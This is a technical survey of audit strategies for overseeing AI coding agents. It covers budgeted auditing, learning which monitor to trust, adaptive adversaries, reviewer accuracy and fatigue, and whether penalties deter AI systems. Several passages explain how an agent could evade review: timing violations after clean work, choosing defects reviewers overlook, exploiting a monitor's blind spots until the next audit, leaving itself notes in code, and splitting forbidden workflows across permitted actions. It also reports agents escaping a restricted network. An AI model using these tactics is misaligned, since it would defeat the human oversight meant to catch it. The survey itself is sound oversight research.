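Suppose the hospital can audit 10% of these alerts. Without warnings, the attacker gains 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 on average, so it attacks, and the hospital loses 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 100 = 350. With warnings, the hospital can use these probabilities:

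| | Audit | No audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| No warning | 0% | 40% | 40% |

An employee who sees a warning has a 1 in 6 chance of an audit and can't tell which warnings will lead to one. Continuing with a violation is then worth (5/6) × 400 − (1/6) × 2,000 = 0 on average, so even a slightly higher chance of an audit makes quitting the better choice. The hospital now loses 400 only when it sends no warning, so its average loss falls from 350 to 160.

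The audit rate is still 10%, and Yan and colleagues prove that warnings never change the best audit rates. In this example, an attacker who responds as the model predicts never gets caught, because it quits after a warning and faces no audit otherwise. *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) studies both this kind of rule, in which the auditor checks only after a warning, and rules that link warnings and audits probabilistically.

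### Spending the budget alert by alert

The system has to decide whether to send a warning before it knows how many more alerts will arrive that day. For each alert, it takes these steps:

1. It uses past logs to estimate how many alerts of each type are still to come.
2. It divides the remaining budget among the types and works out which type an attacker would prefer. Only that type gets warnings.
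3. It calculates the four probabilities and draws at random whether to warn.
4. It subtracts the chance of an audit, given that draw, from the remaining budget. In the example, a warning uses up a sixth of an audit and silence uses up nothing, for an average of 0.1.

Near midnight, the system estimates from the logs that almost no more alerts will arrive, so it might use up its remaining audit budget. A late attacker could then act without risk of an audit. To prevent this, the system stops lowering its estimate once it expects few more alerts.

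Yan and colleagues tested the method on 15 days of hospital logs, using the 41 workdays before each day as history. There were about 461 alerts a day. The table shows how much warnings reduced the hospital's expected loss, compared with the same game without warnings. The cost is what the hospital loses, on the payoff scale above, each time a warning deters an employee who has a legitimate reason to open the record.

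| Audits per day | Share of alerts | Reduction if a lost access costs 1 | Reduction if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| 50 | 11% | 47% | 36% |
| 70 | 15% | 77% | 69% |

These figures are based on reserving 1% of the budget for employees who back out after a warning and then try again. Without warnings, deciding alert by alert did about as well as planning all the audits at the end of the day, so almost all of the improvement came from the warnings.

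### When warnings add nothing

Warnings don't help if they scare away too many ordinary users. Yan and colleagues prove that they add nothing if warning every remaining user who triggers the attacker's preferred alert type would cause a greater loss than a missed attack. The break-even point can be lower. In the example, warnings save 190 and go to 60% of users, so they stop being worthwhile once the loss from warning everyone exceeds 190/0.6, or about 317. If 18.6% of ordinary users quit after a warning and 197 alerts of this type are still to come, the break-even loss is about 8.7 per abandoned access. Warnings may become worthwhile later in the day, when fewer users are left to scare away.

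This calculation assumes an attack is certain. If attacks came only once every hundred days, the cost per lost access would have to be a hundred times lower to break even.

Warnings also bring no benefit in a zero-sum game, even if using them has no downside. In the example, the attacker gains 160 on average with or without them. The hospital benefits only because the attempts it prevents would have gained the attacker nothing on average, while the hospital would have lost 190. If its loss always equalled the attacker's gain, it would lose 160 either way. The 2018 policy and the trained policy both come from zero-sum models, so warnings could not have improved on the best policy in either model.

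An attacker might also keep trying until it gets no warning. In the example, no warning means no audit, so the attacker is then as well placed as a fully informed adversary. The audits set aside for repeated attempts are meant to prevent this, but 1% of a budget of 50 is half an audit a day. That might be enough at a hospital where such attempts are rare, but a coding agent that submits 1,000 changes a week would have many more chances to try again.

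The 18.6% figure is the share of employees who abandoned their requests after seeing the hospital's existing warnings, according to three months of logs. The model treats all of these employees as ordinary users, but some may have been snooping. To measure deterrence, the hospital could show warnings at random and investigate both the abandoned requests and the completed ones.

### Floods of false alarms

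An attacker can also try to overwhelm reviewers with decoys, which can use up the audit budget, as in the secretary problems, or interrupt a reviewer who is already looking at something important. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, study this in a simulated control room, without real alert logs or human subjects. Their defence makes some incoming alerts less noticeable so that the reviewer can finish the current one.

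Their analysis covers a reviewer who always switches to the newest visible alert. If alerts arrive at random times and the system hides the next m of them, the chance of finishing an inspection in time is

e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^m/m!)

where x is the time an inspection takes divided by the average gap between alerts. Halving the inspection time therefore helps as much as halving the rate of alerts.

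Suppose an inspection takes 20 seconds and an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average, so x = 2. With no alerts hidden, the reviewer finishes 14% of inspections. Hiding the next three alerts after each inspection starts raises this to 86%. But the reviewer then starts only one inspection for every four alerts, so the share of all alerts that get a complete inspection rises from 14% to just 21%.

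In the full simulation, the system learned how many alerts to hide based on their source and apparent seriousness. This reduced modelled losses from attacks by up to 20%, but it did not help when decoys were easy to produce and made up more than 80% of the attacks. The simulated attacker followed a fixed random pattern, so the 20% figure doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker that adapted to it.

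## Can an auditor learn where to look while the adversary adapts?

The policies tested on alert data relied on a model of what the attacker wants. An auditor without such a model can try to learn from its own audits. Online learning theory offers good guarantees for this when the adversary doesn't react to the audits. If it does react, the usual guarantee can hold even while the auditor does badly, and a more meaningful guarantee is possible only if the adversary's memory is limited.

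### Learning which monitor to trust

Suppose the software company has ten automated monitors that each mark every change as safe or harmful, and it doesn't know which is the most reliable. The company releases or blocks each change on the advice of one monitor. A human audit of a change shows which monitors were right about it. The company's regret is the number of changes on which it followed wrong advice, minus the number of mistakes the best single monitor made.

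This problem is called label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for it. With N monitors, T changes and B audits, the best possible regret is of order T√(ln N / B). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a method that achieves this:

1. Give every monitor a weight of 1.
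2. For each change, pick a monitor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Audit the change with probability B/T, using a separate random draw.
4. After an audit, multiply the weight of every monitor that was wrong by e^(−ηT/B), where η is a learning rate. Without an audit, leave the weights alone.

With 50 audits for 1,000 changes, the company has a 5% chance of seeing each mistake a monitor makes, and it counts each one it sees as 20 mistakes. Each mistake therefore counts as one on average, even though the company never sees most of them.

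The best learning rate is η = √(2B ln N)/T, or about 0.015 here. A monitor then loses about 26% of its weight each time an audit shows it was wrong. After 50 audits, a monitor with 10 observed mistakes has about 21 times the weight of one with 20.

The proof tracks the total weight. It can't fall below the weight of the best monitor, but it shrinks whenever the monitors the company tends to follow are wrong. The company therefore can't make many more mistakes than the best monitor, and its average regret is at most

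ηT²/(2B) + (ln N)/η

A high learning rate increases the first term because the company overreacts to a few audits, while a low one increases the second because the company follows bad monitors for too long. The best rate makes the two terms equal, at about 152 each, which gives a bound of T√(2 ln N / B), or 303 mistakes in 1,000 changes.

Divided by T, this bound no longer depends on the horizon:

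| Audits | Excess mistakes per 100 changes, 10 monitors | Excess mistakes per 100 changes, 1,000 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 53 |
| 500 | 10 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5 |

Adding candidates weakens the guarantee only slightly, but 50 audits are too few to make it useful. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that with only two monitors, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.14T/√B, which is about 20 for the company. The adversary can make one monitor right more often than the other by a margin too small for B audits to detect reliably.

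These bounds are for average regret, and the random draws can exceed the budget. Another version of the method stays within the budget and limits the actual regret, both with 95% probability, but the company would need about 345 audits to bring the regret bound below 1,000 mistakes.

An auditor may need fewer labels in easier cases. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) choose what to audit based on what the learner has seen. If one expert is better than the rest on average, their method needs roughly √T labels, or about 1,000 for a million changes, while keeping the best worst-case guarantee.

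As with the bandit algorithms, low regret does not protect against rare violations. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that labels every change safe makes only one mistake per 1,000 changes.

### When watching doesn't help the adversary

An adaptive agent might see which monitor the company followed on earlier changes and plan its next change accordingly. For ordinary regret, this often makes no difference. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that an adaptive adversary is no worse than an oblivious one if the learner's probabilities depend only on past outcomes and not on its own past random choices.

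Such a learner's probabilities depend only on the sequence of outcomes, not on its own picks. A guarantee against an oblivious adversary covers every sequence, so it also covers the one an adaptive adversary produces. Over 1,000 rounds, there is at most a 5% chance that bad luck in the learner's picks adds more than 39 mistakes.

The method with random audits doesn't quite meet this condition, because its probabilities also depend on which changes it audited. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore prove its bound against adaptive adversaries directly. A version that follows the same monitor until the next audit has the same bound only against oblivious adversaries. If an agent saw which monitor the company was following, it could exploit that monitor's blind spots until the next audit.

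*Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) points out that when the learner sees the truth in every round, the best worst-case regret is of order √(T ln N) against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. The two cases differ when the learner must also protect privacy, meaning that its choices must reveal little about the data from any one round. If the privacy requirement is strict enough, regret must grow in proportion to T against an adaptive adversary but can grow more slowly against an oblivious one.

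### Why low regret can mislead

Ordinary regret compares how the auditor did with how another policy would have done on the same outputs. But the agent produced those outputs in response to the auditor's actual decisions, and it might have behaved differently under the other policy.

Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, give the example of a police chief who chooses each day between heavy and light inspection of the roads. These are the chief's payoffs:

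| | Drivers speed | Drivers obey the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy inspection | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Light inspection | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The chief scores higher with light inspection whether drivers speed or obey, so any method that makes ordinary regret vanish ends up choosing light inspection almost every day. Drivers get 1 from speeding under light inspection, 0 from speeding under heavy inspection, and 0.8 from obeying. They therefore speed, and the chief gets 0.2. If the chief instead commits to heavy inspection on slightly more than 20% of days, drivers do better by obeying, and the chief gets about 0.94.

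Ordinary regret ranks these policies in the wrong order. Constant light inspection has no regret, because heavy inspection would have been slightly worse on days when everyone was speeding. The much better policy has a regret of about 0.06 a day, because light inspection would have earned 1 if drivers had still obeyed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore concludes that ordinary regret has no "natural interpretation" when the adversary is adaptive.

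Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define an alternative called policy regret. Write f_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the loss in round t after the auditor has taken actions x₁ to x_t. If the auditor actually takes actions X₁ to X_T, its regrets against always taking action y are the averages of

ordinary regret: Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)

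policy regret: Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

In the second formula, the adversary reacts to y from the start. If each action is a daily inspection rate, constant light inspection has a policy regret of about 0.74 per day against the better policy.

The two measures are equal if the adversary is oblivious. They are also equal if agents respond only to the current round's announced policy, as in the earlier result on learning audit policies with EXP3.

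### Adversaries that never forget

Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that keeps penalizing the method for its choice in the first round.

Any auditor has a probability of at least one half of either auditing the first change or skipping it. The agent knows the auditor's method, so it can tell which choice is more likely. If the auditor makes that choice, the agent causes a loss of 1 on every later change, whatever the auditor does. Otherwise, the agent causes no loss. Over 1,000 changes, the auditor loses at least about 500 on average, but would have lost nothing by always making the other choice.

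The auditor's ordinary regret is zero because auditing and skipping lead to the same loss in every round. Learning doesn't help, since the auditor has no information before the first choice and can't undo it.

### Adversaries with short memories

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary's behaviour depends only on the auditor's current action and its last m actions. Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret by working in batches:

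1. Let the algorithm choose a policy, and follow it for τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. Give the algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if the batch were a single round.
3. Repeat with the next batch.

The adversary can react to the previous batch only in the first m rounds of a new one. After that, it behaves as if the auditor had always followed the current policy. There are T/τ batches, so these reactions add at most Tm/τ to the regret. Longer batches reduce this amount but leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. With EXP3 and the right batch length, policy regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. If the learner observes only the loss of the policy it used, no method can do substantially better in general, even when m = 1.

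An auditor should use this method to choose between audit rates, and make a new random draw for each output. If the auditor repeated one decision, such as "skip", for a whole batch, the agent could predict the next decision.

Learning this way is slow. With two candidate policies and an adversary that remembers five rounds, the bound falls below 0.1 per round only after about 2.1 million rounds. If the auditor knows the length of the adversary's memory, it can use longer batches and reach that level in about 330,000 rounds.

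### Adversaries that leave and are replaced

Blocki and colleagues consider a different kind of limited memory. Their "k-adaptive" adversary reacts to everything it remembers, but every k rounds it forgets everything and starts again. An example is a hospital's series of temporary staff, each of whom has seen none of the audits before their arrival.

Suppose tourists stay for seven days and speed from the second day unless they have seen a heavy inspection. The police chief does best by inspecting heavily on the first day of each stay. If tourists obey the limit on the first day, the chief averages 0.96 a day, compared with 0.31 under constant light inspection. If they speed that day, the averages are 0.88 and 0.20. A fixed schedule works here because every new tourist arrives without knowing the schedule.

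A coding agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier reviews resembles these tourists, if it can't leave itself notes. Blocki and colleagues found that regret minimization is impossible against an adversary that always remembers the last k rounds, because such an adversary can use its own actions to remind itself of much older events. A coding agent could do the same by leaving a comment in the code.

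Their games also let the payoff depend on recent history, as when a second privacy breach in a month hurts a hospital more than the first. Their results cover the regret of an auditor compared with all fixed strategies, which choose each action according to the most recent outcomes:

| Adversary | Auditor doesn't see the adversary's actions | Auditor sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | No efficient exact method, but an efficient approximate one | An efficient approximate method |
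| Adapts within k rounds | No efficient exact method | No efficient exact method |
| Never forgets | No method at all | No method at all |

The "no efficient exact method" entries depend on the assumption that NP and RP differ. If they were equal, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would have a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false to satisfy as many conditions as possible. In the game, the adversary presents the variables to the defender one at a time, and the defender earns a reward only by satisfying a condition the adversary drew at random. A defender with low regret would satisfy nearly as many conditions as the best solution, and finding a solution that good is known to be hard.

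The approximate methods leave a permanent gap γ in average regret. Their running time grows as the number of possible recent histories raised to a power proportional to 1/γ, so halving the gap roughly squares the time. Blocki and colleagues leave open whether an efficient approximate method exists for adversaries that adapt within k rounds.

An auditor can avoid the computing problem by considering only a short list of strategies. Blocki and colleagues give a method for this that also works in blocks of rounds, but it learns slowly. With ten strategies and payoffs that depend on the last seven outcomes, its bound takes about five billion rounds to fall below 0.1 per round.

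### When liars have a future to lose

An auditor can get by with few audits if the audited parties want to keep dealing with it. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies K agents who compete in each of T rounds for one resource, such as computing time at a non-profit organisation. Each agent knows how much it would gain from the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a figure to a planner. The planner gives the resource to one agent and can't charge for it or take it back, but can then audit the winner's report.

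If the planner audits winners at a fixed rate, reducing the welfare loss requires proportionally more audits. Dai and colleagues instead adapt the audit rate and use later rounds to punish lies. Their mechanism, mentioned earlier, needs on average order K³ log T audits over T rounds and has a total welfare loss of order K².

A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a caught liar gets nothing in any later round, and an honest agent expects to gain 0.1 per round. With s rounds still to come, a liar risks losing 0.1s. A lie gains at most 1, so an audit probability of 10/s is enough to deter it. Adding up these probabilities gives about 47 audits for 1,000 rounds and 116 for a million. When fewer than ten rounds remain, even an audit that is certain to happen may not deter a lie, but the resulting loss doesn't grow with the total number of rounds.

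In practice, the planner doesn't know what an honest agent expects to gain, so it has to estimate this from reports that agents may have distorted. The mechanism therefore lets agents flag estimates they consider biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that doing so is in the agents' interest.

The result assumes that the agents play an equilibrium and that each agent's gains are independent draws from a fixed distribution unknown to the planner. In the main version, audits always reveal the truth, though Dai and colleagues extend the mechanism to some kinds of imperfect audit. The number of audits is an average, not a hard budget. The threat also fails against an agent that values a single violation more than everything it could gain later.

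### When nobody reacts to the audits

Learning where to look is easier without an adversary. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* divides human labels among tasks, such as survey questions, for which an AI model predicts people's answers. A task's difficulty is the variance left in the human answers after making the best use of the predictions. If all tasks are equally important and labels cost the same, the best number of labels for each task is proportional to the square root of its difficulty, so a task four times as difficult gets twice as many labels.

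Task difficulties are unknown at first, so the method starts with three labels per task. It then repeatedly chooses the task where another label seems most useful, with a bonus for tasks whose difficulty is still uncertain. On synthetic data, the saving mentioned earlier of up to 22.7% was at least 17.9% at budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

In the real survey, where the savings were much smaller, the even split was more accurate with fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. The main problem was questions with only two possible answers. If most of the early answers to such a question happened to agree, it looked easy, and the method moved on before its estimate was accurate.

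A hostile agent could cause this error on purpose by submitting clean test changes until the company rarely reads them, then hiding a violation in one. The method's guarantee doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes the answers to each task come from a fixed distribution. Reserving some audits for outputs chosen at random limits the damage, as it does with suspicion scores.

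## What happens to the guarantees when human reviewers miss violations?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful change will recognize the harm. But reviewers can read a violation and approve it, so the bounds need to include the audit accuracy q.

### Audit accuracy in the bounds

Staff who choose their audits at random catch a single violation with probability qB/T, because they read the change that contains it with probability B/T and then recognise the violation with probability q. If q is the same for every violation, no method can guarantee a higher probability. Whatever method the staff use, the agent can find a change that they read at most 5% of the time, and they recognise the violation in a fraction q of those readings.

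Auditing more changes can't raise the chance of catching a single violation above q, the probability that a reviewer spots a violation when reading the change that contains it. Staff who read all 1,000 changes once still miss the violation with probability 1 − q.

The competitive ratio doesn't reflect missed violations when the clairvoyant auditor used for comparison relies on the same reviewers. That auditor misses the same share of violations, so q cancels out and the ratio stays at T/B, or 20. Against a clairvoyant auditor with perfect reviewers, the ratio is T/(qB), which is 200 for q = 10%.

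### An experiment with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review a coding agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

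The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

At a 5% audit rate, the number of violations that gives the staff a 95% chance of at least one catch is about

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05q)

| Audit accuracy | Chance of catching a single violation | Violations for a 95% chance of at least one catch |
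|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 58 |
| 39% | 2% | 152 |
| 13.6% | 0.7% | 440 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1,200 |

Perfect audits would probably catch an agent that commits 58 violations in the week's 1,000 changes, but if reviewers miss violations as often as Anthropic's testers did, the agent could make almost half of the changes harmful before the staff were as likely to notice any.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk and were answering prompts in the middle of other work, whereas an auditor is there to look for problems. Careful code review may well do better than 13.6%, but it may also do worse, because these commands were clearly dangerous and a flaw in a long code change can be much less obvious. No adversary chose commands to get past the reviewer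 or the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

Other studies provide some evidence of the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the users had let the agent act without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested permission rules in a user study and found that, under one design, users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions in which agents went too far.

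### The agent can choose what reviewers miss

Multiplying the old guarantee by an average q gives too strong a guarantee if some violations are harder to recognise than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent, whose code in some tasks contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 39% of these defects overall, but the rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. These two rates are rough because each comes from only 12 people.

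The guarantee depends on the lowest reviewer accuracy the agent can find, not on the average. At a 5% audit rate, the chance of catching a defect would be 2% if reviewers had average accuracy on it. An agent that knows which defect reviewers overlook will choose that one, and the chance falls to 0.4%.

The staff can recover a little of the guarantee if they can tell before an audit which changes could hide hard-to-recognise violations. Suppose reviewers recognise 75% of the violations that could occur in half of the 1,000 changes, but only 8% of those that could occur in the other half. The staff should spend 45 of their 50 audits on the second half, which gives them at least a 0.72% chance of catching a violation in either half, compared with 0.4% if they spread the audits evenly. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) analyses a more general game,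 in which the hider prefers places with low detection rates and the seeker tries to even out the chances of missing an item. But if the agent can put a hard-to-recognise violation in any change, moving audits around doesn't help.

Asking reviewers how confident they are won't reveal the violations they miss. In the Python study, participants who failed to fix a hidden defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

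An agent can also lower q by timing its violations. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, an adaptive agent would benefit from waiting for a run of clean work before it misbehaves.

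Reviewers also seem to miss more violations when violations are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* describes a consistent finding that people searching for a target miss it more often when it appears in 1% of trials than when it appears in 50%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and has been hard to reduce. These are visual searches, so the effect may be smaller or larger in code review. Under the earlier rule, an auditor needs roughly 3/(αq) audits, where α is the share of outputs that are violations and q is the chance that a reviewer catches a violation they examine. If an agent cuts α from 10% to 1%, the auditor needs ten times as many audits with the same q, and twenty times as many if q also falls by half.

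Some violations can't be seen in any single output. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. If a reviewer must read two particular changes to see the problem, 50 random audits include both only about 0.25% of the time, so even reviewers who make no mistakes will almost always miss it. Reviewers can avoid this by reading related changes together, but each audit then takes longer.

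### Does a second reading help?

If two reviewers each recognise a violation with probability q, the chance that both miss it is

(1 − q)² + ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For q = 13.6%, two independent reviewers catch 25% of the violations they read. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives an example with more accurate readers, who make errors 10% and 5% of the time. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 5% if they share them.

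Reviewers can make the same errors without talking to each other. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises software reliability research from the 1980s, which found that separately written versions of a program tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

In Anthropic's figures, the human testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If every command had gone to both, they would have caught 89.6% together, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier caught alone. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

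AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that wants a second automated opinion should therefore probably use a model from a different developer.

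Second readings can still catch what the first reader missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and a second reader who didn't know the first one's verdict added 82. But the second reader recalled about 7.5 women for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 per cancer for the first.

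Unlike a hospital that reads every mammogram, the software company can read only 5% of its changes. If all changes look alike, a second reading is a poor use of a fixed budget even when errors are independent. At q = 13.6%, reading 50 changes once catches a single violation 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.63% for reading 25 changes twice. The staff should start second readings only after they have read every change that could carry the violation once.

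### Tired reviewers and the size of the budget

Reviewers may also become less accurate as they read more. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so some of the gap may reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many. Still, a decline would fit the research on vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a well-documented tendency for people to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch.

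One way to account for missed violations is to count an audit with accuracy q as a fraction q of a perfect audit. If a reviewer's accuracy is 17% for the first 50 audits and 5% after that, the first 50 count as 8.5 perfect audits and the next 50 as 2.5. Giving the second 50 to a fresh reviewer with the same starting accuracy would raise the total from 11 to 17.

In this example, the tired reviewer's extra audits still add something. But a larger budget does harm if it makes the other audits worse, for example when staff have to read more changes in the same hours. Suppose they recognise 40% of violations when they read 50 changes carefully, and 8% when they skim 200. The careful readings are worth 20 perfect audits and the hurried ones 16. In the Python study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't,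 although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* bases its warning about busy approval gates on a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. With 125 actions, the safest policy was to send the reviewer 64% of them, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending all of them let through 57%. When the reviewer's accuracy began to fall only after 50 actions, the safest share to send rose to 72%. This fatigue curve is an assumption, as is the one in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which has a warm-up period before accuracy declines.

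The budget B should therefore be the number of outputs that staff can read well, which may be far below the number they could open. That number also depends on how much they have to read for each output. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

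A reviewer who checks only an agent's answer, and not the log of its work, has zero accuracy on violations that the answer doesn't reveal. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used only one fly's movements, and its answer happened to fall within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

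Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing such records because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the harm can last beyond a single session, because people who mostly approve an AI system's work lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Their position paper reports no new measurements, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. There is therefore little direct evidence on how fast q falls in ordinary work.

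The order of reading matters if the agent can predict it. Staff who review changes as they arrive may be most tired on Friday afternoon, and the agent can save its violation for then. If they wait until the week is over and shuffle their 50 sampled changes before reading, they review each one with the same average accuracy.

A company can estimate its own q by planting known errors among the outputs, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. It can also give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss these errors. The estimate is rough unless the company plants many errors. If reviewers catch 7 of 50, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. Each planted error also uses up an audit. The estimate covers only the kinds of error the company thought to plant, and a hostile agent might choose another kind.

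### Inspection games with errors

Missed violations also weaken the threat of punishment. Von Stengel assumes that an inspection always catches a violation, but mentions earlier work by Rinderle on sequential games in which inspectors can miss violations and raise false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses the term "imperfect inspection games" for games with both kinds of error.

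For an agent that plans a single violation, missed detections fit into the earlier formulas. If the staff read the harmful change, the agent loses f with probability q and gains 1 otherwise, so its average loss is

q(1 + f) − 1

The plan ends there in either case, so the game is the same as one with perfect audits and this smaller penalty in place of f, as long as the smaller penalty isn't negative. For f = 19 and q = 13.6%, the penalty shrinks to 1.72. With 50 audits for 1,000 changes, an agent that watches the audits gains 0.86 on average against the best policy, up from 0.10 with perfect audits.

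If q is below 1/(1 + f), the agent gains from a violation even when the staff are certain to read it. For f = 19, that threshold is 5%, which is about the accuracy of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

False alarms make honesty less attractive. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns a clean change with probability α, and the agent then loses f just as it would for a real violation. If the staff read each change with probability p, honesty is at least as good for the agent as a violation only if

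p · [q(1 + f) − αf] ≥ 1

With f = 19 and perfect audits, an audit rate of 5% is enough. With q = 13.6% and no false alarms, the required rate is 37%, and if reviewers also condemn 5% of clean changes, it is 56%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the agent does better by committing the violation even if reviewers read every change.

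## Can audits deter an AI system?

The audit rates that make honesty worthwhile are based on the assumption that the agent weighs its gain from a violation against its loss from getting caught. The detection guarantees don't depend on this assumption. The software company's random checks are as likely to reach a deliberate violation as an honest mistake, even if the agent would ignore any penalty.

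Deterrence can prevent violations even in changes that nobody reads. But to rely on it, the company has to know what the agent gains from a violation and how much a penalty would matter to it, and for an AI system both are guesses. Suppose audits are perfect and the staff read 20% of changes because they think the penalty is four times the gain. If the agent doesn't care about the penalty, the staff still catch 20% of its violations. If they had read only 1% of changes because they thought the penalty was 99 times the gain, they would catch 1%. Replacing audits with heavier penalties therefore leaves less protection if the penalties don't work.

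### What could count as a penalty?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people decide whether to break the law by comparing what they would gain with the chance and severity of punishment. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI. They say a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it, so the model doesn't have to want or fear anything.

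Negative training reward can work as a penalty. Suppose a developer scores a model's work with the payoffs from the inspection games, with 1 for an uncaught violation, −f for a caught one and 0 for honest work. Training then tends to make violations rarer only if they score below zero on average, the same condition that would deter a calculating agent. The developer can also make f as large as it likes, while a person's penalty is limited by what they have to lose.

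Training penalizes only the violations that auditors catch, so the model may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. Gans and Holden (2026) warn in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that a nominal sanction does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions. If nobody trains the model further after release, a low audit score has no effect on it.

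The company could also threaten to withdraw the model from use. This threat can deter only a system that gives some weight to staying in use when it makes choices, and it stops working once the system expects to be withdrawn anyway. Gans and Holden describe a similar problem in an incident from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their restricted network and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would make them lose only the credit for the task, so agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose.

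Restricting what an agent can do, for example by removing its access to the company's servers, limits the damage even if the agent doesn't mind being restricted. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the July incident, finds that cutting off access to the targets works whatever the agents believe about their chance of detection. This is a reason to restrict agents from the start rather than hold restriction back as a threat.

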